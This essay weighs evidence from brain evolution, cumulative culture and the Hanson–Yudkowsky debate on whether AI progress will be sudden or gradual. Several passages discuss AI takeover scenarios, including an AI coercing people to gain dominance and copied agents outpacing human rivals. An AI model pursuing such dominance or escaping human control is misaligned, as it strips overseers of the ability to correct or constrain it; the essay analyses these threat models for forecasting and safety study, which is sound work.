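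However, humans may once have used an invention to support larger brains. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel estimates that every billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day. At that rate, a human brain with 86 billion neurons uses 516 kilocalories a day, about a quarter of the body's total. Modern humans have 60 billion more neurons than an ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain, and these need an extra 360 kilocalories a day, which great apes probably cannot get from their diet. She argues that cooking may have removed this limit by letting people get more energy from food in less time.

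If she is right, a tool helped make larger brains possible, and our ancestors could then use those brains to make better tools. Yudkowsky's examples all come from much later, so this does not contradict his claim about farmers and scientists. But the feedback was slow because natural selection had to enlarge the brains.

### From evolution to engineering

The argument needs a premise that connects how hard intelligence was to evolve with how hard it is to build. Yudkowsky argues that engineers should generally find each step easier than natural selection did, because they can plan ahead. For example, evolution has produced freely rotating wheels only a few times, since a half-formed wheel is useless to an animal, but engineers can picture the finished wheel before they make it.

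Even if all the steps are easier for engineers than they were for evolution, the last ones might still take a long time. Yudkowsky imagines engineers needing 80 years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*, and says he would be "astonished" if this happened. Complex animals became common about 550 million years ago, and evolution took only the last 1.8 million years to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. If engineering followed the same proportions, the step that took 90 years in his example would take about three months.

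He does not claim that the proportions match so closely. He expects a short final step because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture, so anyone who could build a *Homo erectus* brain would already have built most of a human one. This argument is persuasive if engineers follow evolution's route. But if they reach the same level of performance by a different method, they may still have most of the work ahead of them, and they could infer little from the shortness of the last evolutionary step.

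Recent AI has not closely followed evolution's route. In a 2021 online debate about takeoff speeds with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky described the language model GPT-3 as less deeply general than a chimpanzee but better than one at many tasks involving human text. He still thought that human origins were evidence about possible designs for minds. Evolution can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, yet humans became capable in many more areas than chimpanzees. He inferred that a small change to a design can sometimes bring a wide range of abilities at once. Christiano objected that evolution was not selecting for the kind of usefulness that AI developers seek.

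Biology gives this inference some support. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* attributes the size and structure of the human brain mainly to fast foetal brain growth that continues into early infancy because the activity of a few genetic regulators changed. But such a change works only on a brain that has already evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Engineers cannot infer from it whether their own designs are one small change away from a similar gain.

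### A threshold for learning from culture

In a conversation with Tobias Baumann, Lukas Gloor attributes the human advantage to a threshold. He argues that a creature above a certain level of ability can absorb its whole culture and use what earlier generations discovered, while one slightly below that level gets very little of this benefit. A modest difference in ability can therefore produce a huge difference in power. Gloor suggests that AI might have a similar threshold for self-improvement.

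Gloor also thinks the value of intelligence depends on the available tools. A lion would eat Einstein if they met in the wild, but might not eat a local hunter who knew how to avoid lions. A superintelligent machine in the Stone Age would probably run out of electricity before it accomplished anything. The same machine would have many more tools today, and perhaps more still in a hundred years. He therefore thinks a quick AI takeover becomes more likely as technology advances.

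In his view, hominids went through a similar process. Early culture made intelligence more useful, intelligent hominids added to the culture, and the richer culture made intelligence more useful still. This makes a sudden rise in human power easier to explain, but it weakens Yudkowsky's inference about difficulty. If a growing stock of tools made each small gain in intelligence more valuable, selection for intelligence would have become stronger over time. Brains could then have kept improving at a steady pace even if each new mutation added less intelligence than the one before.

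The reward for intelligence can also shrink. Gloor gives the example of poker, where the best player's advantage over the average player is smaller than it was five years earlier. Teaching sites and software have spread the skills, and players have already found most of the easy improvements. He thinks this matters less for broad goals such as gaining influence, where much more remains to be discovered.

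A threshold creates another problem for the argument, because a species can start accumulating knowledge only once. Suppose that going from no sharing of knowledge to 1 per cent of perfect sharing made a population a thousand times more productive, but going from 1 per cent to 100 per cent only doubled its productivity. Machines that shared everything perfectly would then have a far smaller advantage over humans than humans gained over chimpanzees.

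Yudkowsky accepts that humans have crossed such thresholds but doubts they have gone far beyond them. People cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to another or make thousands of copies of their best scientist, whereas AI systems could do both. He also points out that the printing press brought large gains long after people learned to speak and write. These are good reasons to think some major gains remain, but they do not show how large the next one will be or how close AI is to it.

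### How hominid brains grew

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) carried out the most detailed recent test of the fossil evidence in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They asked whether brains grew gradually within each species or jumped in size when new species appeared. They collected 285 measurements of skull capacity from fossils up to about seven million years old and 431 estimates of body mass.

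Many fossils have uncertain dates, and experts disagree about which species some of them belong to. To allow for this, the researchers made 1,000 versions of the dataset with different plausible values and paired them with 1,000 possible family trees. They counted an effect as significant only if it passed their statistical test in at least 95 per cent of the runs.

They divided each fossil's age into the average age of its species and the fossil's distance from that average. This let them separate two possible trends:

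- **Between species.** After allowing for body mass and ancestry, they found no tendency for later species to have larger brains.
- **Within species.** Later members of a species tended to have larger brains than earlier members of the same species.

Later species had larger brains overall. Püschel and colleagues attribute this to gradual growth within each lineage, and argue that new species kept the larger brains because their bodies were also larger. The number of times a lineage had split into new species did not help predict its brain size. This result contradicts the view that brains grew in short bursts separated by long periods without change.

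Within species, brains also grew faster in more recent lineages. The correlation between a species' growth rate and how recently it lived was 0.74, or 0.9 without the Neanderthals, whose brains grew fastest of all. An earlier study by Miller, Barton and Nunn, *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, also found acceleration. They compared models using a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity, where lower is better. A model with a steady trend towards larger brains scored −17.56, and one that also included acceleration scored −23.38.

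Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no matching estimate of body mass, so the researchers assigned each of these a random value from the range for its species, accounting for age and region where they had enough fossils. They got similar results when they filled in the missing values another way and when they classified the species differently.

*Endocranial volumes and human evolution* nevertheless argues that brain growth was not smooth. Brains grew from about 350 millilitres in the earliest hominids to a peak average of 1,499 in *Homo sapiens* about seven million years later, but the paper finds repeated periods without growth, both in particular regions and across the Old World.

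Yudkowsky's argument can hold under either reading, because it requires only that progress did not slow sharply. Accelerating growth fits it well. But stronger selection may have caused the acceleration, and Püschel and colleagues mention feedback between brains and culture, technology or language as a possible cause. If selection did strengthen, larger brains could have evolved faster without becoming any easier to design.

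### Is the human brain a scaled-up primate brain?

Brain size is an imperfect measure of neuron count. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reviews her laboratory's neuron counts, made by turning brain tissue into a suspension of loose cell nuclei. Across rodent species, a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times heavier. Across primate species, it is only about 11 times heavier, because primate neurons stay about the same size.

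A typical primate brain weighing 1.5 kilograms should have 93 billion neurons. The human brain has about 86 billion, around 7 per cent fewer, whereas a rodent brain of that weight would have only 12 billion. The cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, fits less well, with 16 billion neurons in humans against an expected 25 billion. But a later study, *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, found that the ratio of neurons in the human cortex to those in the rest of the brain is normal for a primate.

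Herculano-Houzel's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* extends these estimates to apes and extinct hominids:

| Group | Estimated neurons in the brain (billions) |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 28 |
| Gorilla | 33 |
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 |
| Several other *Homo* species, from *H. rudolfensis* to *H. antecessor* | 50–60 |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 |
| *H. heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 |
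| Modern humans | 86 |

The neuron estimates for extinct species come from skull capacity, so they are not independent evidence about the pace of growth. But they show that whether growth sped up or slowed down depends on whether it is measured in neurons or percentages. If *Australopithecus* had 31 billion neurons, then using Yudkowsky's dates, its descendants gained about 10 billion per million years up to *Homo erectus* and 13 billion per million years after that. In percentage terms, growth slowed slightly, from about 24 to 20 per cent per million years.

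These counts partly support Yudkowsky. An existing kind of brain, with about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, was enough hardware for a species that could reach the Moon. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability may rise exponentially with the number of neurons, and perhaps sharply at certain thresholds, because neurons work in combination.

The counts also weaken one of his supporting arguments. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in better algorithms. He reasons that if a larger brain had been enough, humans would have evolved much sooner, since organ size can change quickly. But if a shortage of food limited brain size until people learned to cook, the slow growth of brains is not evidence that better algorithms were evolving.

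The number of neurons cannot settle this, because brains with similar numbers may have different wiring. *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* reports the scientist Holloway's view that reorganisation of the brain mattered at least as much as growth. The total alone does not predict ability either. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, although Herculano-Houzel had expected humans to have more than any other animal. About 97.5 per cent of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement.

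The number of neurons in the cortex may be a better guide to cognitive ability. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* gives 16 billion for humans, 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion for chimpanzees. This measure still doesn't easily explain *Homo floresiensis*, which made tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, close to the size of a great ape's.

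### Slow growth in brains and late growth in power

The fossils and neuron counts are consistent with brains growing over millions of years and human power over the environment rising mostly in the last ten thousand. Neanderthals had about as many neurons as people have today but never farmed or built cities.

This history supports the case for a sudden AI takeoff in one respect, because it shows that a gradual change in a mind's machinery can lead to an abrupt change in what it can do. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of human brain technology but less than 10 per cent of the human impact on the environment. Likewise, steady improvement in AI systems would not guarantee a steady increase in their effects on the world.

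But the timing counts against treating human origins as a precedent for minds that rapidly redesign themselves. Human power grew fastest when brains were no longer getting larger, and *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports that they have shrunk since their peak in the late Palaeolithic. Yudkowsky allows that some genetic improvement in intelligence may have continued after farming began. He cites claims that human genetic change sped up a hundredfold, though he suspects much of it concerned things like diet and skin colour. Accumulated knowledge and larger populations are more obvious causes of the recent rise.

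An AI might not need thousands of years to build up this knowledge, because people have already written much of it down. That would favour a quick takeoff if reading were enough to acquire it. In his exchange with Gloor, Baumann says an AI could plausibly learn what is on Wikipedia, but would have more trouble with skills that nobody has written down and tools that require a body.

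## The view that progress comes from many minds and tools, and so will be gradual

Several writers, including Baumann, accept that tools explain human success but expect AI to advance gradually. They argue that a machine more intelligent than any person would still have to learn or replace much of what billions of people have built and written down before it could get far ahead of everyone else.

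### What people have that lions lack

The exchange between Gloor and Baumann began with the claim that intelligence is our only advantage over lions. Baumann credited the advantage to weapons and the long cultural evolution behind them. Gloor objected that hominids had driven large animals to extinction on several continents. Baumann was reluctant to count this as an achievement, because a species does not act like a single agent. He argued that humans came to occupy a new ecological niche, technological civilisation, and some species died out because they could not adapt.

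They also disagreed about why a lion cannot use human tools. Gloor thinks the lion lacks the necessary intelligence. Baumann thinks it is also unlucky, because billions of people have made tools and passed on knowledge for other humans, and nobody has done the same for lions. He thinks tools for lions, or at least for chimpanzees or elephants, are physically possible, though he doesn't claim anyone would make them. Gloor replied that the whole point of intelligence is to make good use of tools, so it is hard to imagine a tool for a less intelligent user. Baumann pointed to elephants, which have larger brains than humans but use tools for little more than scratching themselves with branches. He suggests that intelligence also serves other purposes, such as finding mates and gaining status.

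Gloor's other example is John von Neumann, who achieved far more than a person with an average brain could have. Tools alone cannot explain such differences between people in the same society, who can use the same tools. This is a good argument that intelligence matters, and Baumann agrees that intelligence correlates strongly with power in the modern world. But von Neumann did not outproduce all other mathematicians combined, which is closer to what a single machine would have to do to leave the rest of the world behind.

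Baumann regards much of the dispute as semantic. He thinks a smarter-than-human AI has a decent chance of achieving dominance, perhaps by coercing people into doing things it can't do itself. He mainly doubts that any single scale measures intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but Baumann suspects that this reflects separate abilities that happen to correlate. He cites Hanson's explanation that most mental tasks use many abilities at once. If two tasks each depended equally on ten unrelated abilities and shared five of them, scores on the two tasks would have a correlation of 0.5 even though no general ability existed.

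If Baumann is right, machines could be far better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. He gave Go and image recognition as examples of early successes and expected common sense and social skills to take much longer. But he wrote this by 2017, before large language models, which learn many skills from the same training. Their breadth makes it less likely that machines will master one domain at a time, though it does not show that machines will surpass people in every domain at once.

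### Tools that build tools

Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, goes further than Baumann and describes intelligence itself as a collection of tools. In his account, RNA is a tool that built DNA, and DNA built brains, so it is "tools all the way down". He accepts that differences in IQ matter, but he doubts Gloor's idea of a threshold beyond which a mind can improve itself rapidly. He thinks progress usually comes from many abilities that support one another. Better materials, for example, help people harvest more energy, which helps them produce more knowledge and still better materials.

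Vinding compares intelligence to a country's GDP, a single informative number that depends on countless things. He argues that nobody expects GDP to explode when it reaches a certain level, so there is no reason to expect it of intelligence. But the growth rate of the world economy has risen sharply in the past, as Vinding himself points out, which makes the comparison less reassuring. He doubts that such a rise will happen again, partly because recent growth in the economy and in computer hardware gives little sign of it.

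He also disputes Gloor's claim that a quick AI takeover becomes more likely as technology advances. He argues that a more advanced society would have more capable defenders and know more about the risks, and that an AI would have more technology to master before it could take control. These points are reasonable, but some of the same technology could also help the AI, so it is unclear which side would gain more.

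Vinding's main example of machines already improving machines comes from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel designs microprocessors with large teams of people and computers. Its engineers use computers with its faster chips to run more detailed simulations and hand more design work to software, which helps them design even faster chips. Naam calls Intel a self-improving superintelligence because no unaided person could do what the company does, but he reports that its growth has slowed as it has become larger. He says growth in Google's revenue, staff and servers has slowed in the same way.

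Intel's history shows that a feedback loop can exist for decades without producing an explosion. However, a company's growth is a poor measure of how fast its products improve. Intel could run out of new customers while its chips kept getting faster at the same rate. People also took part in every round of design, so the example does not show how fast the loop would run without them.

### Hanson's UberTool

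*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from 2008 in which Hanson imagines a company that tries to exploit a loop in which people use each tool to improve the next. For example, they might use tool A to improve B, B to improve C, and C to improve A. If the loop is short and each tool greatly improves the next, the whole set may improve quickly for a while. Hanson thinks such bursts usually run out, and that no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

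Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, that claims to have found an exceptionally good set of tools. It plans to spend millions improving them and to keep the main improvements to itself. Once its costs are low enough, it plans to enter most of the world's industries and dominate them. Hanson asks what evidence would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

He then gives a real case that came close. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier and in more detail than almost anyone else. Yet his tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. He lost most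 of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

Hanson doubts that Engelbart would have done much better if he had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer. Most tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate as a large community builds and uses the tools. If that is also true of AI, a small team with a brilliant idea would still have to wait for others to develop the many other insights it needs.

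Yudkowsky replied that the important difference is recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thinks this explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Like farmers and scientists, Engelbart's team could not use their gains to improve the brains that did the work. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. Engelbart's failure is not enough evidence to settle the disagreement, because it is a single case and a shortage of money may explain part of it.

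Hanson also lists conditions that affect how far one competitor can get ahead of the rest. A leader gains less when rivals can find out how its product works, when they share technical standards, and when quality depends on many small choices rather than a few crucial ones. He thinks farming and industry produced less dominant winners than the origin of life did, mainly because information leaked more easily. But these conditions concern the gap between competitors, not the speed of progress. If every laboratory copied every advance within a week, no one would have a large lead, but the whole field could still progress very fast.

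### Intelligence and "techne"

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, give another argument that the role of tools makes progress gradual. They distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from techne, a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, but techne has improved considerably and varies more from person to person. They conclude that if machines overtake people in techne, the transition will probably be "prolonged rather than explosive", and that human organisations could keep AI under control.

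Suppose, for example, that the most capable person has ten times the techne of the least capable, and that machine techne doubles every year. A machine that has just overtaken the least capable person would need about 3.3 years to overtake everyone. If the most capable person has a thousand times as much as the least capable, it would need about ten years. But the time depends just as much on how fast machines improve, which the differences between people do not determine. If machine techne doubled every week, a machine would cross even the thousandfold range in about ten weeks.

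### Were earlier intelligence explosions social?

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, apply the many-minds argument to current AI. All three belong to a research team at Google. They use "intelligence explosion" more broadly than Good did, for any great rise in intelligence, including those before computers. In their view each earlier explosion produced a new social unit that could think collectively, and none was an upgrade to individual brains:

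- **Primate groups.** Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups and not with the difficulty of the habitat.
- **Language.** People could build up knowledge over generations without anyone having to work all of it out again.
- **Writing, law and bureaucracy.** Institutions could coordinate people for longer than any member's lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the wider economy.

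They argue that large language models continue the sequence because the models learn from the accumulated writing of human societies. In their view, the next explosion will involve eight billion people and perhaps trillions of AI agents, and intelligence will grow "like a city". They call the picture of a single machine raising itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong", and want researchers to design institutions for AI agents, with roles and rules like those of a courtroom.

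The essay's evidence comes mainly from experiments on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. These chains often contain something like a debate, in which the model takes different points of view and uses each to question and check the others. The researchers prompted the models to do more of this and found that it helped explain why such models do better on hard problems. Models also became more conversational when training rewarded them only for correct answers. The experiments support the claim that debate improves reasoning in these models.

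The forecast goes much further than the experiments. It depends on AI following the path of earlier transitions, which Evans and colleagues do not test. They also do not compare social causes with brain growth, although humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees. And because the debates they found took place inside single models, one machine might be able to contain a whole society. They also do not predict that the change will be slow, and write that the intelligence explosion has in a sense already begun.

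### How accurate copying lets culture accumulate

All these writers rely on cumulative culture, which humans have and other animals mostly lack. One likely reason for the difference is transmission fidelity, the probability that a learner copies a skill correctly from someone else. If each person teaches a skill to one other person, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chain lasts on average for 1/(1 − *p*) transmissions, counting the one that fails. That is 10 transmissions at 90 per cent fidelity, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. Small improvements in copying can therefore make a skill last much longer, which gives people more time to improve it or combine it with something else.

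Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, used simulations to find out whether this effect could start cumulative culture. Each simulated group began with two simple skills out of a possible ten and went through 5,000 events. At each event, one of four things happened:

- The group invented another of the ten simple skills.
- It combined two skills into a new one.
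- It modified a skill to make a new version.
- It lost a skill, usually one of the less useful ones.

The simulation contained no individual learners. Lewis and Laland used the rate of loss to represent fidelity, because groups that copy skills more accurately lose fewer of them. They varied the four rates and ran each set of values ten times. Culture accumulated only when losses made up at most half of the events, and it became much richer when losses fell from 50 to 40 per cent. They combined the number, complexity and usefulness of the skills into one score. When each rate was considered separately, loss explained 75 per cent of the variation in this score, combination 30 per cent and modification about 10 per cent. The rate of invention from scratch had no significant effect.

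A threshold near one half follows almost directly from the simulation's set-up. If each creative event adds one skill and each loss removes one, a group with a loss rate of 60 per cent loses 0.2 skills per event on average and soon has none. With a loss rate of 40 per cent, it gains 0.2 per event, or about 1,000 skills over the whole run. The simulation shows how slightly better copying could turn stagnation into growth, but the threshold of one half was not measured in any real population. Lewis and Laland note that nobody had measured typical copying fidelity in different species.

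Their results support Hanson's view that progress consists mostly of small additions to what already exists. But they built part of this conclusion into the model, since no one in it can invent a complex, highly useful skill from nothing. They defend this assumption by pointing to the lack of much evidence that human inventors do so. The model would not cover a superintelligent machine that could.

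Fidelity also matters in other studies. In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations that already learned from one another needed a fidelity above about 85 per cent for social learning and large brains to evolve under a wide range of conditions. Populations whose members at first learned mostly on their own needed nearly 100 per cent, which may help explain why cumulative culture is so rare. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews laboratory studies in which chains of volunteers make things such as paper aeroplanes and baskets. The products are more likely to improve over successive "generations" when people can teach or talk to one another, and they can improve even if nobody understands why a design works.

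These findings favour the claim that human success came from inheritance, but they are also compatible with a sudden rise in human power, as is Gloor's threshold for learning from culture.

### Three million years of stone tools

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, looked for the start of this process by comparing the complexity of stone tools from the past 3.3 million years. In their summary, reproduced in Bownds (2024), *Cumulative human culture began ~600,000 years ago, during the Middle Pleistocene*, they date the end of a long period of simple tools to about 600,000 years ago. Popular Archaeology's *Origins of cumulative culture in human evolution* uses an Algerian cleaver as an example of the preceding period. The cleaver is still close to the baseline, which is roughly what toolmakers could manage without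 building on generations of improvements.

Other evidence points to roughly the same time. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) mentions controlled fire, hearths and wooden structures that people built with hafted tools, which have a stone blade fixed to a handle. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that hafting is extremely difficult to learn just by watching, partly because it requires using an adhesive skilfully.

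If cumulative culture began 600,000 years ago, hominids had already been making stone tools for 2.7 million years, more than four-fifths of the record of stone toolmaking. This long gap counts against the claim that a species that makes tools must soon build on them at an increasing rate.

The date is uncertain, however. According to Lewis and Laland, many archaeologists think that *Homo erectus* already benefited strongly from cumulative culture. They cite its hunting, its use of fire and its skilfully made hand axes, which date from about 1.8 million years ago. *The acheulean handaxe* questions whether hominids learned to make these axes entirely from one another. If they did, it is hard to explain why technology changed so much faster after the axes disappeared between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago.

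Early toolmakers may have been good at preserving a skill without improving it. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the dates of African Oldowan sites long enough to suggest that people had ever forgotten how to make the tools, which are mostly simple flakes. People might still have reinvented such simple tools after a short interruption. But if the knowledge did survive for so long, accurate copying was not enough to make culture accumulate, and people also had to modify and combine what they copied.

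### Tasmania and the size of a population

If progress depends on many minds, a shrinking population should lose some of its technology. Henrich (2004) argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that this happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Aboriginal Tasmanians had only about 24 items in their toolkit. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, fishing nets and spear-throwers.

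Some of the difference arose after the separation. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago there was only one for every fifteen, and bone tools later disappeared altogether. Fish bones also disappear from sites across Tasmania about 3,800 years ago. Henrich mentions the possibility that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, but says his argument does not depend on them.

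In his model, *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation, whose skill is *z*. A typical learner falls short by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. Learners also vary, by an amount β, and a few do better than their teacher through luck or a useful mistake. Henrich describes their results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. With this distribution, the expected skill of the best learner is

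*z* − α + β(ln *N* + 0.577).

The skill improves over the generations if β(ln *N* + 0.577) is greater than α, and deteriorates if it is smaller. Larger populations do better because they are more likely to include someone who surpasses the teacher. Take β = 1, with α = 4 for a simple skill and α = 7 for a complex one:

| Learners | Change per generation, simple skill | Change per generation, complex skill |
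|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| 300 | +2.3 | −0.7 |

When the population falls from 1,000 to 300, people keep improving the simple skill but gradually lose the complex one. Henrich thinks this matches Tasmania, where some stone tools improved slightly while other technologies disappeared.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its application. In small-scale societies, children usually learn first from their parents, and there is no good evidence that everyone copies the best person available. The link between population size and skill disappeared when the researchers simulated learning only from a parent, as it had in earlier simulations where learners copied the most common behaviour. Henrich had defended his assumption as cautious, since skills that decline when everyone learns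 from the best teacher should also decline when people learn from worse ones. But that argument does not show that a larger population would do better under other ways of learning.

They also dispute the history. Bone points are the only artefacts that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which all took more skill. A model of how complex skills are lost should not predict that people would keep the canoes and lose the bone points.

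Evidence from other societies is mixed. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits among 40 farming and herding groups. But Vaesen and colleagues, including Mark Collard, found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause, and only two supported the predicted link between population size and toolkit complexity. Those two did not control for specialisation, which is more common in large societies and lets some people spend their lives on a difficult craft. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that, among hunter-gatherers, environmental risk predicts toolkit complexity better than population density does.

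Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that the number of minds determines the pace of technology. Inherited knowledge can still be essential to human success, because even a small group may keep and improve a large stock of it if its members teach well or specialise.

### A society of machines

The main objection to the gradual view is that if knowledge accumulates through many minds that learn from one another, AI systems could form such a society far more quickly than people did. A developer can copy a trained AI system a million times and let the copies share what they discover, whereas people, as Yudkowsky noted, cannot copy their best scientist. One can accept nearly all of the gradual view's claims about the human past and still make this objection.

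Software can also be copied perfectly, which removes the problem of imperfect copying at the centre of Henrich's model. With α = 0 and β = 0, a population of any size keeps its most complex skills. Evans and colleagues describe AI agents that already split into several versions, give one another parts of a task and recombine the results. A million such agents might collect the thousands of small insights that Hanson thinks a new tool needs. Together, they could far surpass people even if no single machine moved far ahead of the others.

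Vinding replies that even with a million times as many agents working on software, hardware production and energy would soon limit progress, and overcoming those limits would mean advancing the whole economy. Suppose each round of improvement takes six months of research and six months of building and testing hardware. If AI reduced the research to almost nothing, each round would still take six months, so progress would only double in speed. But if a round took eleven months of research and one month of building and testing, the same change would make progress twelve times as fast. Vinding's reply works only if the stages that AI cannot shorten take up a large part of each round, and he gives no measurement of that share.

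Copying also has limits. A million copies need about a million times as much computing power as one copy running at the same speed, so a developer with a fixed supply of chips must choose between more copies and faster ones. Identical copies also start with the same knowledge, so they would have to study different problems before they could teach one another anything new. Sharing every result immediately might not be the best approach either. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that human groups whose members have only partial contact can be better at accumulating improvements.

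These limits might slow a society of machines, but its rivals might still be unable to keep up. One company could own a million copies of the same model. It would then have the large community of tool builders that Engelbart lacked, and it could keep its improvements to itself, as UberTool planned to.

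## The view that the speed and continuity of AI progress are unsettled

Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Hanson all use the past to forecast AI, but reach different conclusions. Someone could accept every fact they cite and still have no good reason to prefer one forecast to the others. This is the main argument for suspending judgement about how fast AI will improve and whether it will make a sudden jump.

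### The choice of reference class

Forecasters often rely on a reference class, a set of similar past cases, but people disagree about which cases are similar to AI. If AI resembles the evolution of humans, a small change in design might make it far more powerful. If it resembles the industrial revolution, growth should speed up across the economy. If it resembles an ordinary new technology, it should spread for some decades and then level off.

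Yudkowsky complains that everyone who uses this method seems to pick a different reference class and get a different answer. Kurzweil chose the growth of computing power. Hanson chose the few transitions that greatly sped up growth, including farming and industry. In a 2008 blog post, he inferred that the next transition would take a few years at most and that the economy would then double every week to month. A participant in an online discussion chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", a class with a success rate of zero.

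Past trends differ so widely that counting how many were exponential doesn't help predict AI's growth. When programmers run the same chess program on exponentially faster hardware, its rating rises only linearly. Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but the power of its chips grew exponentially at a higher rate. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Most of these trends were fairly regular, so he thinks each had its own causes. AI's growth will also have its own causes, so it is not a random draw from the earlier cases.

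### Extending a trend or modelling its causes

Psychologists use the term "outside view" for an estimate based on similar cases rather than the details of the present one. It often works well. For example, people are usually too optimistic about when they will finish their Christmas shopping, and picturing the details makes them more so. They do better if they recall when they finished last year. Hanson recommends this approach for AI. He argues that new theories are far too easy to invent, so forecasters should rely on ideas that have already worked on familiar subjects.

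Yudkowsky replies with the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When it stopped doing so in order to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the trade-off shifted. Lucas concluded that economists who want to know whether a pattern will survive a change in conditions should model its causes.

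Moore's law might break in a similar way, because it describes how fast human engineers have improved chips. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months and the researchers themselves run on computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, the one after that takes four and a half, and computing speed becomes infinite after 36 months.

Yudkowsky does not believe this figure, but he thinks the reasoning contains an important hint. He imagines minds that run a million times as fast as ours, doing a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and thinks it would be strange if they still needed 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. When he put a similar point to Kurzweil, Kurzweil suggested that the difficulty of improving chips might grow at the same rate as machines' ability to improve them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should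 match.

He is right that a trend in human research need not continue after machines take over the research. But he concedes that his own model makes only vague predictions, and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. Nobody knows exactly how the difficulty of improving chips has changed over time, because we can observe only how fast people overcame it. A forecaster who models the causes therefore has to guess the numbers that determine whether a takeoff lasts months or decades.

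### What people can infer from their own existence

People have only one history to learn from, and they could not have lived on a planet where intelligence failed to evolve. This makes the evolution of intelligence on Earth weaker evidence that intelligence arises easily.

Suppose that intelligence evolves either on half of all suitable planets or on one in a million, and that both possibilities seem equally likely at first. Finding intelligence on a randomly chosen planet would make the odds 500,000 to one that it evolves easily. But nobody chose Earth at random. If there are enough planets, observers will exist somewhere in either case, and all of them will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet. On this reasoning, the odds stay even. However, philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, and some of their theories don't require this correction.

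The claim about human tools has the same weakness. People can discuss an AI takeoff only in a society that has already built computers, so they cannot use their own path from stone tools to computers to estimate how often toolmaking species get that far.

The timing of evolution still provides some evidence. Yudkowsky, drawing on work by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, considers "hard steps", which would usually take longer than the time available. He compares them to five locks that lockpickers must open within five hours, although some locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred. The few who succeed are lucky with every lock and spend about as long on the easier locks as on the harder ones.

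A simpler case with two locks shows why. Lock A takes anything from 0 to 200 hours to open and lock B anything from 0 to 20, with every time in the range equally likely. In any six-minute interval within its range, A has a 1 in 2,000 chance of opening and B a 1 in 200 chance. The chance that A takes about an hour and a half and B about half an hour is therefore the same as the chance of the reverse, 1 in 400,000. Someone who opened both within two hours could not tell from the times which lock was harder.

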